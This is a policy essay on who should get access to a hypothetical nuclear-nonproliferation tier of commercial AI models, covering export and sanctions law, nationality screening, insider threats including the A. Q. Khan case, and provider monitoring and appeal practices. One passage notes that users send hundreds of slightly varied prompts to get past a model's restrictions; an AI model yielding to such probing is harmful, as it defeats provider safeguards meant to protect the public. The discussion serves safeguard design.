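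How far this reaches probably depends on the question. An estimate of how much uranium a foreign plant has already enriched is quite different from technology for running the plant, but an explanation of how its operators could increase its output is much closer, whoever asks. The research exemption may protect a think tank that intends to publish its results, but it suits the IAEA less well because much of the agency's analysis stays confidential. The department has given general authorisation for IAEA inspections of US reactors and for officially approved IAEA visits to US nuclear sites, but neither resembles an analyst in Vienna asking an American company's model about a plant in a third country.

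A provider can ask the department for an advisory opinion, which normally takes about 30 days, or ask the department's general counsel for a legally binding view. Doing either before opening a tier would be sensible, since wilful violations are crimes.

A theory that Commerce did not use in June adds to the uncertainty. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Harvard Law Review points out that this theory would remove the argument about "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. The theory fit Fable 5 poorly, because Commerce named the models and no particular outputs. It would fit a nuclear tier better, because such a tier exists to give fuller answers on a subject the government already controls in detail.

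Sanctions depend mainly on where people live and whom they work for. The US Treasury's rules on Iran forbid American companies to supply most services to people in Iran or to the Iranian government. The ban does not normally cover an Iranian citizen who has settled in Vienna and works for an Austrian institute, but it does cover employees of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wherever they are. The rules on North Korea are similarly broad. Those on Russia are narrower, though they cover some cloud-based services.

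US sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", but only those that already exist. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that a model's answers qualify, but a model writes its answers on request. An analyst in Tehran could more safely read a published report on enrichment than ask a model to discuss it.

Providers add their own restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of supported countries that omits China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These lists apply according to where the customer is. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country. A Chinese citizen at a university in Geneva can therefore be a customer, even though a Swiss citizen at the Geneva branch of a Chinese company cannot.

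The table applies these rules to a hypothetical visiting fellow at a Washington think tank who was born in Iran, later also became a French citizen, and has no green card.

| Rule | What decides | Is published information exempt? | The visiting fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Whether the user is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee | Disputed, since the order covered whole models | Barred |
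| Commerce's deemed-export rule | Latest citizenship or permanent residency, and sometimes the current employer | Yes | Treated as French |
| Part 810 | Every citizenship and permanent residency; for enrichment and reprocessing, any foreign national | Yes, but unpublished analysis of it may not be | Treated as French and Iranian |
| Sanctions | Where the user lives and for whom they work | Yes, if it already exists | Usually allowed |
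| Providers' country lists | Where the customer is; for Anthropic, also who owns the organisation | No | Allowed |

A cautious provider may decide to admit only US citizens and permanent residents, though the law doesn't require this. The US Justice Department accused SpaceX of similar overreach in 2023, when it sued the rocket company for allegedly discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs and wrongly blaming export rules. The department dropped the case in 2025.

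### Inspectors and emigrants

The IAEA employs people from more than 100 countries. Its statute puts competence and integrity first in recruitment, but also requires the agency to hire from as many parts of the world as it can. Staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own. The mix of nationalities is part of why states accept the agency's findings, since a purely American inspectorate would persuade few people in Tehran or Beijing.

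A tier that admitted only some nationalities would be awkward for the agency to use. Inspectors and analysts work on the same files, and a manager could hardly assign enrichment questions to Canadian staff because their Pakistani colleagues had no access to the software. Some member states would also complain that the agency was letting the US government rank its staff.

Inspected states already have a say in which inspectors they receive. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency sends a government each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality. The government can refuse the inspector, or withdraw its consent later, without having to show that the inspector did anything wrong. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter can go to the agency's board.

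Iran used this right heavily in 2023. In September it withdrew its consent for several inspectors, having recently rejected another. *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023) described them as some of the agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of enrichment. Iran had removed about a third of the core group assigned to it. Grossi accepted that the agreement formally allowed this but called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented". According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023), Iran's foreign ministry said it had excluded the inspectors in retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain.

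In November 2023 Grossi still described the exclusions as a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to VOA. A year later Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. The question of individual inspectors became much less important after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement to resume inspections, signed in Cairo that September, lasted until November.

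The agency stopped its work in Iran again after further attacks in February 2026. By 4 June, the date of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. In mid-November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A few days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the agency had still not been allowed into the sites bombed in 2025.

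The agency has had to rely more on what it can see from outside. The June report describes commercial satellite images of damage at the Natanz enrichment plant and of regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. An inspector whom Iran has rejected can still do this kind of analysis in Vienna. These inspectors would be among the best users of a nuclear tier, because they know how Iran's plants operated when inspectors could still visit them. If a US rule excluded some of them because of their nationality, the agency would again lose some of the benefit of their knowledge, as it did when Iran rejected them.

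Outside the IAEA, much of the expertise on a country's nuclear programme comes from its own nationals and emigrants. They read the language, know which university department supplies which laboratory, and can tell a real company from a front. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly named Natanz as a secret nuclear site, some months before the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of it. How the group learned of the site is still disputed. The group had an obvious political motive, and some of its later claims did not hold up, so emigrants' information needs checking like anyone else's.

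An emigrant may also be the only person on a small team who can read a procurement notice in its original language. A colleague with an eligible nationality could question the model instead, but would miss things in the answers that the emigrant would notice. If the two work side by side, the colleague can easily share those answers, so excluding the emigrant protects very little.

### How Britain screens foreign researchers

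Britain has screened foreign students for proliferation risk since 2007. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), many foreigners need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, mostly in science and engineering. Applicants describe the proposed work, their education, past jobs, publications and funding, and name referees. Each certificate covers a particular course or project, so a substantial change requires a new application.

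Nationality determines who has to apply for a certificate. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a few other countries are exempt. A German can study reactor physics in Manchester without a certificate, but a Brazilian or an Iranian needs one. Officials then look at each applicant's record and plans, so nationality alone need not decide the outcome.

The *Guardian* reported in March 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, up from 13 in 2016 and 128 in 2020. Some of this increase came from changes to the scheme. It originally concerned weapons of mass destruction, but the government added advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and extended the checks to researchers as well as students in 2021. The figures don't include the number of applications, so they do not show how an applicant's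 chances changed. They also do not show how many of the 1,104 posed a real danger, and the Foreign Office may not know.

A provider could copy ATAS's individual assessment, its link between a certificate and a project, and its division by subject. A Pakistani student of nonproliferation policy in a politics department would not normally need an ATAS certificate, but one studying nuclear engineering would. Similarly, the provider of a nuclear tier could ask about nationality only for access to detailed questions on enrichment plants, and not for trade or imagery work.

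Without the Foreign Office's access to intelligence, a provider's reviewers would be more likely to rely on an applicant's nationality, because it would be one of the few facts they could confirm.

ATAS also exempts citizens of friendly countries. This saves officials a lot of work, but it leaves a gap that any state could exploit by recruiting a willing German or Canadian.

### Whether nationality should count

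The best reason to consider nationality is that some governments can pressure their citizens abroad in ways that others can't or don't. A state can threaten an analyst's parents, refuse to renew a passport or hold up an inheritance. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even a loyal analyst who has spent years exposing a government's weapons programme may give in when its police visit a brother.

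Intelligence services find it easier to recruit people who share their language and have reason to travel home to the service's country. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. A reviewer who ignored nationality altogether would lose information that might matter.

Nationality is weak evidence about any one person, and a state can get round checks on it. In the late 1980s Iraq obtained centrifuge designs from German engineers who had worked on a European centrifuge programme. The engineers did it for money, and a check on Iraqi passports would not have stopped them. An intelligence service that knows a provider distrusts its citizens will approach somebody else, such as a Belgian researcher in debt or a research assistant with a good reference.

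How much risk a provider removes by excluding a nationality depends heavily on how much more likely those citizens are to be compromised than other applicants. Suppose that 1,000 analysts apply for a tier, and 50 of them are citizens of a state that the provider fears. If a hostile service controls one in 100 of those 50 and one in 1,000 of the others, the expected number of compromised applicants is 0.5 in the first group and 0.95 in the second. Excluding all 50 would remove about a third of the risk and turn away an average of 49.5 honest analysts. If one in ten of the 50 were compromised, excluding them would remove about 84 per cent of the risk.

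Nobody has published actual rates for nonproliferation analysts, but the higher figure is more plausible for people whom a state has sent abroad and still employs than for emigrants in general. North Korea lets few citizens travel except on official business, so a North Korean passport combined with a current North Korean employer would be a very strong warning sign. Millions of Iranians and Chinese people live abroad for ordinary reasons, and many of those who study their home country's weapons programme do so because they oppose it. In both cases, the person's employer and present ties are better evidence than the passport. The calculation also leaves out substitution, which makes exclusion less useful whatever the true rate is.

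Blanket exclusion also treats people as suspects for something they did not choose and often cannot change, since some states make it very hard to renounce citizenship. It would give dual nationals a reason to hide a second passport, which would leave the provider knowing less than before. The tier would also lose expertise on the countries where analysts most need it, since excluding Iranians, for example, would do the most harm to the study of Iran.

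Asking about ties directly would be more accurate than relying on nationality, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's test of family, professional, financial and employment ties is a reasonable starting point. Employment is the easiest to check, and an analyst who works for a state weapons institute should not get access, whatever passport they hold. Family ties are the hardest, because a company in San Francisco can't find out who is pressuring an applicant's relatives in Isfahan. A list of those relatives would also be worth stealing. A provider would do better to ask applicants whether they are concerned about such pressure and let them choose more limited access, without treating a yes as grounds for refusal.

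Citizenship would then prompt further questions in a few cases, but would never justify a refusal by itself unless the law required one. The law may well limit access for enrichment questions, because Part 810 can require specific authorisation for any foreigner. A provider could ask the Department of Energy to authorise named institutions together with their foreign staff, as Commerce did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. The IAEA would be the natural institution to name first, since the Department of Energy already authorises some of its work in advance. An independent analyst in Jakarta or São Paulo would have no institution to apply through and would need to apply individually.

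## Misuse by approved users

Checking an applicant's employer, record and current ties shows who is applying, but an approved user may later change or lose control of the account. Whether a nuclear tier is worth having therefore depends partly on how much harm a few approved users could do compared with how much the rest would gain.

A genuine analyst may decide to misuse their access, or a hostile intelligence service may recruit or coerce them. An outsider may steal an approved user's account, or the user may share it. A weapons programme may also apply for access through a front organisation that looks like a research institute.

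### What vetting can catch

Vetting does little to stop an analyst who decides to misuse their access only after approval, because there is nothing to find when they apply. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Leonid Smirnov, who stole highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 after many years as a trusted employee. Only later monitoring could catch such an analyst, perhaps by showing that their questions had moved away from the approved project. Even that might fail, since such questions can resemble ordinary work.

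Governments can also use undercover agents to catch insiders who try to sell secrets, but a provider can't. In 2003, according to the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD (2010), an employee of the defence contractor British Aerospace tried to sell missile secrets to a supposed Russian agent who worked for British security.

Vetting may catch an analyst whom a hostile service recruited before the application, for example if the analyst hides an employer or a source of income. It can't catch someone whom the service approaches a year later. Coercion is even harder to screen for, because it works on loyal people. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 theft of £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to act together to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the managers to help.

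A coerced analyst's best protection is probably a safe way to report the threat. A provider would do better to suspend the analyst's access, without blame, until the danger has passed than to close the account permanently, because analysts would soon stop reporting threats if they lost their accounts for it.

Vetting gives no protection against a stolen account, because the owner may have passed every check honestly. Strong log-in rules can prevent many thefts, and monitoring has a fairly good chance of catching the rest, because a thief may sign in from a new place, work at different hours or ask about other subjects. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen business log-ins, which the company finds difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Account sharing is harder to notice if the second user is a colleague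 in the same office who asks similar questions.

A front organisation is the one case where vetting is more likely than monitoring to detect the problem. To pass vetting, it needs a history, funding, publications and staff whom other analysts know. If it passes, monitoring may not help much, because it uses the model the same way from the first day and there is no change to notice.

Weapons programmes have probably used front companies before. In 1979 the MP Tam Dalyell told the British parliament that an alleged dummy company in Swansea had bought electrical equipment and sent it to Pakistan (Hansard, 1979). The minister would not discuss individual firms, but said companies could legally export general-purpose goods without a licence.

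Anthropic asks small security-testing firms for a business registration that is at least a year old. That would do little to stop a government from using a front company, since it could easily register one and wait a year. For a nuclear tier, references from people the provider chose would be better evidence that an applicant is legitimate.

### The Khan case

The best-known precedent is A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Citizens of any other country needed approval from the three governments' joint committee to see confidential information about the centrifuges.

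Albright, in *Peddling Peril*, draws on a classified Dutch report from 1979 to explain how FDO avoided the committee, which nobody consulted about Khan. The firm described Khan's job as metallurgical research and estimated that he would see only information below the level that required approval. His supporters added that he wanted to settle in the Netherlands, but nobody checked whether he had applied for citizenship. The Dutch security service investigated him and found nothing suspicious.

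Khan received a clearance for low-level Dutch information but none for British or German secrets. His colleagues ignored the limit. In 1974 FDO sent him to the Almelo enrichment plant to help translate German documents, because he was friendly, knew a lot about materials and spoke German. There he had access to highly classified designs. He took packets of drawings home, and FDO let his wife, who had no clearance, translate classified papers.

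By the time Khan left, he had detailed designs for several Dutch and German centrifuges. He also knew which European companies made the parts, because he had visited some of them for work. Pakistan's first two types of centrifuge were copies of designs he had seen. Khan later wrote that without his contacts the project would have failed very early, since Pakistan lacked the industry to make the parts itself.

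It is still unclear whether Khan decided on his own to help Pakistan or was recruited. By his own account, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister in September 1974, after India tested a nuclear device. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him earlier, and there is some evidence that he was questioning suppliers before he met the prime minister that December. The Dutch inquiry thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him. On any of these accounts, there would have been more for a second check to find in 1974 than there was for the first in 1972.

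Several people noticed something wrong. In 1974 an employee of Urenco's Dutch partner learned that Khan had been making inquiries at its suppliers, but assumed that FDO had its own centrifuge project. In August 1975 a Pakistani official telephoned another supplier and claimed to work for a well-known Belgian nuclear company. The supplier became suspicious because that company had no known use for the equipment, and the Dutch partner heard about it. That autumn the Pakistani embassy in Brussels sent a French company an order that matched details in one of the Dutch partner's reports.

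Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, also became suspicious. In 1975 he made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company about a foreign colleague, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021). The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. The 1979 inquiry dated Veerman's warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan left.

In late 1975, after Khan had asked suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel, officials finally alerted the economics minister, Ruud Lubbers. Lubbers regarded Khan mainly as a commercial threat and did not order his arrest. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work and the security service followed him, but he became more careful and the service found no clear evidence. In December he flew to Pakistan with his family. In 2005 Lubbers said that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to detain him, Expatica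 reported. Prosecution has little value as a threat once the person is out of reach. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned on appeal.

In 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret material. Veerman told the security service that a director had wanted the letter burnt. FDO applied to dismiss him that October, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his dismissal was connected to his reports.

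The Dutch government also kept the affair from its partners for years. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press. In January 1980 the British prime minister still could not give parliament an explanation for the delay, according to Hansard (1980).

### What a model could add

Khan took documents that a commercial model probably does not contain. A model also can't introduce a user to a helpful salesman, and Khan thought such contacts were essential. The model might find possible suppliers in public information, but the user would still have to persuade them to sell.

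In other ways a model could be more useful than a packet of drawings, because it can explain a difficult point several times, find an error in a calculation and answer follow-up questions. A programme that has documents but lacks experienced staff might gain a lot from this, provided the answers were right.

Unlike FDO, a provider that kept its logs would know exactly what a user had asked and what the model had answered, and could close the account in seconds. More than thirty years after Khan's time at FDO, Albright could say only that Khan had "most likely" obtained one of the German designs.

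An approved user's access could easily grow the way Khan's did. An analyst approved for trade records might help a colleague with an enrichment estimate, and nobody would want to stop a popular expert from helping. A nuclear tier should therefore enforce the limits of each approval in the software, so that wider access requires a new decision.

### Controls in existing programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI already ask customers to protect restricted access against insiders. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), written for nuclear sites, goes further because it covers people who could steal nuclear material or sabotage a reactor.

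| Control | Anthropic, upper cybersecurity tiers | OpenAI, biology access | IAEA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Up to 75 or 25, all from the team named in the application | Regular reviews of who has access | As few as possible, each with only the access the work requires |
| Checks on people | Background checks | Background checks where appropriate | Checks before employment, repeated during it |
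| Log-ins and records | Phishing-resistant log-ins, devices the organisation controls, stored conversations | Separation of duties for privileged roles | Access records that nobody can alter |
| Responsibility | Administrators assign access | A named person watches for insider threats and oversees access | Managers learn to spot and report concerns |
| Response | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access | The customer reports suspected misuse within 24 hours; OpenAI may suspend access | The operator investigates incidents and cancels access when someone leaves |

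In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the user limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit, Anthropic suspends the whole organisation's special access until the number is back within it. From 15 December 2026, the company will also require phishing-resistant log-ins in its lowest tier. These rules are most effective against stolen and casually shared accounts.

OpenAI's conditions rely more on colleagues to report problems. According to OpenAI, customers in its biology programme confirm that they have misconduct policies and ways to report problems, such as an anonymous channel. At FDO, such a channel might have brought Veerman's suspicions to someone who could act on them. The conditions also include a duty to report misuse within 24 hours, far less than the four years the Dutch government took.

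Both companies rely largely on the customer's word. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the required controls, and OpenAI asks them to tick boxes. An honest institute will probably take these promises seriously, but a front organisation will make them without intending to keep them.

Small institutes would struggle to meet these conditions, since two analysts can't easily watch each other for signs of disloyalty or separate their duties. A larger university centre could oversee several small groups, though it would then learn what its competitors were working on.

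The IAEA's most useful additions are repeating checks and dividing access by task. Debts, grievances or pressure from abroad may appear years after someone is hired, and the agency suggests temporarily reducing a person's access while managers reassess them. It also recommends that employers consider helping staff with financial or medical difficulties, which may give them less reason to sell what they know.

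Other parts of the IAEA's guidance would be excessive for a think tank. For example, it lists medical and financial records as possible sources for checking someone's trustworthiness. This may be reasonable for a guard at a plutonium store, but an AI company should not collect such records from people who write reports about satellite images.

Even good checks fail if nobody acts on the results. Bunn and Sagan describe the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan, who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009 after openly defending suicide bombers to his colleagues for years. His official evaluations were all positive. The Army kept its more detailed files locally and destroyed them when someone moved to a new post, so Hasan's next supervisors could not see the pattern.

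Analysts often change jobs, so if an institute removes someone for misuse and tells only one provider, that person could apply again through another institute or to another provider. Providers could share confirmed cases, but the analyst should be able to see and challenge the accusation, because a false one could end a career.

### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Nobody has measured how often approved users misuse access or how much harm a nuclear tier could do. A calculation with invented numbers can still show what the risk depends on.

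Suppose that a tier has 1,000 honest analysts and that two further accounts fall into the wrong hands each year. Let *a* be what the tier adds to an expert's existing knowledge, and *g* what its answers add to the knowledge of whoever ends up with them. Both are shares of everything the tier could teach a complete beginner. If *a* were 100 per cent, each honest analyst would produce 5 points of benefit a year. If *g* were 100 per cent, each misused account would do 1,000 points of harm. At lower percentages, benefit and harm fall in proportion:

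*Net benefit = (1,000 × 5 × a) − (2 × 1,000 × g) = 5,000a − 2,000g*

| Added for an expert (*a*) | Who ends up with the answers | Added for them (*g*) | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Another expert | 10% | 500 | 200 | +300 |
| 10% | Someone less expert | 60% | 500 | 1,200 | −700 |
| 40% | Another expert | 40% | 2,000 | 800 | +1,200 |
| 40% | Someone less expert | 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | +800 |

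With these numbers, the tier does more good than harm as long as the recipient gains less than 2.5 times as much as an honest analyst. In this example, a tier that adds little to what experts know has the worst result of all if users can pass the answers to someone less expert, because the analysts gain little and the recipient gains a lot.

The result also depends on how much harm a leak would do. If each misused account could do ten times as much, all four rows would be negative. People who think fissile material is the main obstacle to a bomb will choose a low figure for harm. Those who worry about states that can produce the material themselves will choose a higher one, and no calculation of this kind can settle the disagreement.

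Limiting the number of users helps mainly if it makes organisations choose the people who need access most, or if it leaves few enough users to monitor each one properly. If all users are equally useful and equally risky, halving their number halves both the benefit and the harm, so a tier that did more harm than good will still do so.

An approved user can copy a model's answers to anyone, but some answers, such as those about an enrichment plant's performance, take skill to apply. Pakistan got both the centrifuge drawings and A. Q. Khan, who could explain them. A model can do some of that explaining for a beginner, particularly one who can keep asking questions through the approved user's account.

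A provider could reduce this risk by designing the tier for people who already know the subject. The model could check an analyst's estimate but not produce a complete one from scratch. Experts would still get much of the benefit, while beginners would have no estimate to submit. However, junior analysts would also get less help.

With verification methods, *g* could be much larger than *a* even if the recipient is an expert, because a state hiding a programme might gain more from learning a method's blind spots than an inspector would. This is a good reason to give help with these methods only to official bodies, even if independent analysts get help with material estimates.

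### The price of monitoring

Monitoring is the main defence against every kind of misuse except the use of a front organisation, but it requires keeping conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slightly different prompts to get past a restriction. The company therefore keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days by default.

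An analyst's questions may reveal which site an institute is studying months before it publishes, or include a document that only one person could have leaked. A leaker who works inside a weapons programme could be killed if exposed. An IAEA analyst's questions could also reveal what a state had told the agency in confidence.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read conversation logs. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged a conversation. The company keeps a record of each access that the reviewers cannot change. However, nuclear analysts are more likely than most customers to trigger a flag. Anthropic may keep conversations longer than 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it.

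US courts could also demand the logs. They can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad, and can sometimes forbid the company from telling the customer. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted. Most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute. The order did not cover customers whose contracts already prevented OpenAI from keeping their data.

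Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) criticised Anthropic for overriding such contracts when it introduced the 30-day rule in June. It also warned that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility", because the 30-day period matched a White House plan for companies to share new models before release. The match is weak evidence, since the plan concerned models and not customers' conversations, and ordinary court orders are a better reason to worry about government access.

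In September 2026 Anthropic offered a partial solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse over time and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

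According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company was still phasing in its scheme in November and meanwhile let some eligible customers use Fable models without retention. Organisations with this exemption can join its cybersecurity programme for internal work. A nuclear tier could do the same, and the IAEA would be an obvious candidate because some of its staff are already allowed to see confidential inspection data.

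Some risks remain even when the customer controls the storage. The provider's computers must still process each question, and the large cloud companies are also American. Encryption protects the stored data from a US court order only if the cloud company has no access to the keys. A small institute may lack the money or technical staff to arrange this.

The scheme also works badly against a front organisation, because the organisation's own staff would receive the warnings about its misuse. A provider could reasonably let the IAEA, a national inspectorate or a long-established university centre review warnings about its own use. For a new or little-known institute, someone outside the institute would have to review them. If the institute didn't want the provider to see its work, a trusted university or research body could hold the logs and review the warnings, preferably in a country where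 the institute's sources would be safe from exposure.

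## Whether US companies may decide who does nonproliferation work

A provider with a nuclear tier would decide who gets access, what they may ask, who reviews their conversations and when their access ends. The providers with the strongest public models are American, but many nonproliferation analysts are from other countries, and some of those analysts study the United States. A private company can normally turn down a customer without anyone's permission. It is less clear that it should be able to turn down an analyst without giving a reason, or that the US government should influence the decision out of public view.

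### What a rejected applicant can do

Since no nuclear tier exists, the cybersecurity programmes are the best guide to how such a tier would treat applicants. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion if we see activity that violates our policies". The requirement that it see a violation first gives users some protection, but Anthropic writes the policies and judges whether someone has broken them.

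Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, intending this mainly for people whose circumstances have changed or who have found stronger evidence. This helps someone who forgot a certificate, but applicants who don't know why they were rejected can only guess what to change.

In October 2026 Anthropic published some general reasons why an organisation might not get access. It said it considered what the organisation does, whether Anthropic could confirm its identity, the legal environment, and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to share it. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By early December Anthropic had removed the list from the page.

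These factors could count against a fair number of nonproliferation institutes. Many work for defence ministries, and an institute in a country with a strong intelligence law might fail the test on compulsion even if its own conduct was good. Publishing the list of factors at least lets applicants anticipate such problems, although it doesn't tell them which factor decided their case.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, is not any more open. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants get another attempt, and users who lose access because of their plan or security settings receive a notice of which requirement changed. In a forum thread from mid-2026, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user who had failed four or five times suspected a software bug. A reply, apparently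 from OpenAI's support team, said that the programme did not allow retries or appeals.

OpenAI has apologised to some individual Daybreak users after it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed their access. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. An analyst could lose a tool halfway through a project because of a similar mistake by a provider.

| | Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
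|---|---|---|
| Individual reasons for a rejection | Not promised | Not given after a failed verification |
| Second attempt | After seven days | Sometimes |
| Appeal against a rejection | None described | None described |
| Review by an independent body | None described | None described |

Both companies hear some appeals elsewhere. OpenAI has a form for users who think it deactivated their account by mistake. Anthropic evidently reconsiders some decisions too, since its *Identity verification* page mentions consulting a user's identity records "to review an appeal". A second reviewer inside the company could catch a misread document but would be less likely to question the company's policy.

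Outside auditors may soon see more of how providers work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor could check whether a company applies its admission rules consistently. But a safety audit would more naturally look for users the company should have rejected, so it would do little for an analyst who was wrongly rejected.

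### How the US government influences the lists

A rejected applicant may not know who made the decision. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models and cybersecurity. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Developers and the government select those partners together. The tests used to determine which models the framework covers are classified, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

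The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that arrangements such as the trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

Within weeks the government was limiting who could use new models. It made Anthropic suspend two of them on 12 June. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government knew who the partners were. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts their number at about 20. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

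A Commerce Department centre tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered the centre's questions in Washington. Quartz (2026) judged that the restricted release went beyond the voluntary framework. In early July Commerce cleared the model for general release.

OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, global partners and others. But it also thought cooperating was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. Another provider would probably reason the same way about a nuclear tier and accept excluding a few foreign analysts to get its main product to market.

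The government apparently kept a role after that release. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House called participation voluntary.

In August the administration finished its framework but decided not to publish it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said the framework did not clearly define "national-security risk". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to move oversight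 to a civilian body, wants AI governance to be somewhere "it can be seen and questioned".

All of this concerns cybersecurity, and the claims about individual approvals are second-hand. By the autumn, the only government role Anthropic described was in reviewing its top cybersecurity tier. It also said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad, so the government's influence won't necessarily reduce the number of eligible organisations. But a nuclear tier would probably be treated more like the top tier than the lower ones, because the government already controls nuclear information by law and helped build Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

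Shared control makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The company can blame the government for a rejection, and the government can reply that the company took part voluntarily. Foreign institutes also have to consider how long their access would last. Sobhan reported that after the June suspension, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". An institute in Berlin or Brasília might sensibly avoid building its methods around a model it could lose in a dispute between a company and a government in another country.

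### Analysts who criticise the United States or study its allies

There appears to be no public case of a provider rejecting an analyst for criticising US policy, but a nuclear tier would make such a rejection possible and hard to detect. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, for example, have for many years published estimates of the American, British, French and Israeli arsenals alongside those of Russia and China. Some of these governments would prefer less attention, and Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

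Estimating how much plutonium Israel's reactor has produced takes much the same reasoning as estimating how much North Korea's has. The answers would be about equally useful to a third country that wanted a bomb. A tier that allowed one estimate and blocked the other would protect a diplomatic position without helping nonproliferation.

In 2013 James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, published an article in favour of eliminating nuclear weapons. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the laboratory's reviewers had cleared the article, but that the laboratory then decided it contained classified information. Doyle lost his job the following year, which the laboratory attributed to a lack of funding in his field. Readers of the article could not judge whether the laboratory had a good reason to call it classified, because they could not know which information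 was supposedly secret.

Doyle was an employee with a clearance, so the laboratory had much more power over him than a provider would have over an outside analyst. Still, a reviewer could use a vague concern about sensitive information to keep a critic out of a nuclear tier, and the critic would have no job or contract to defend in court.

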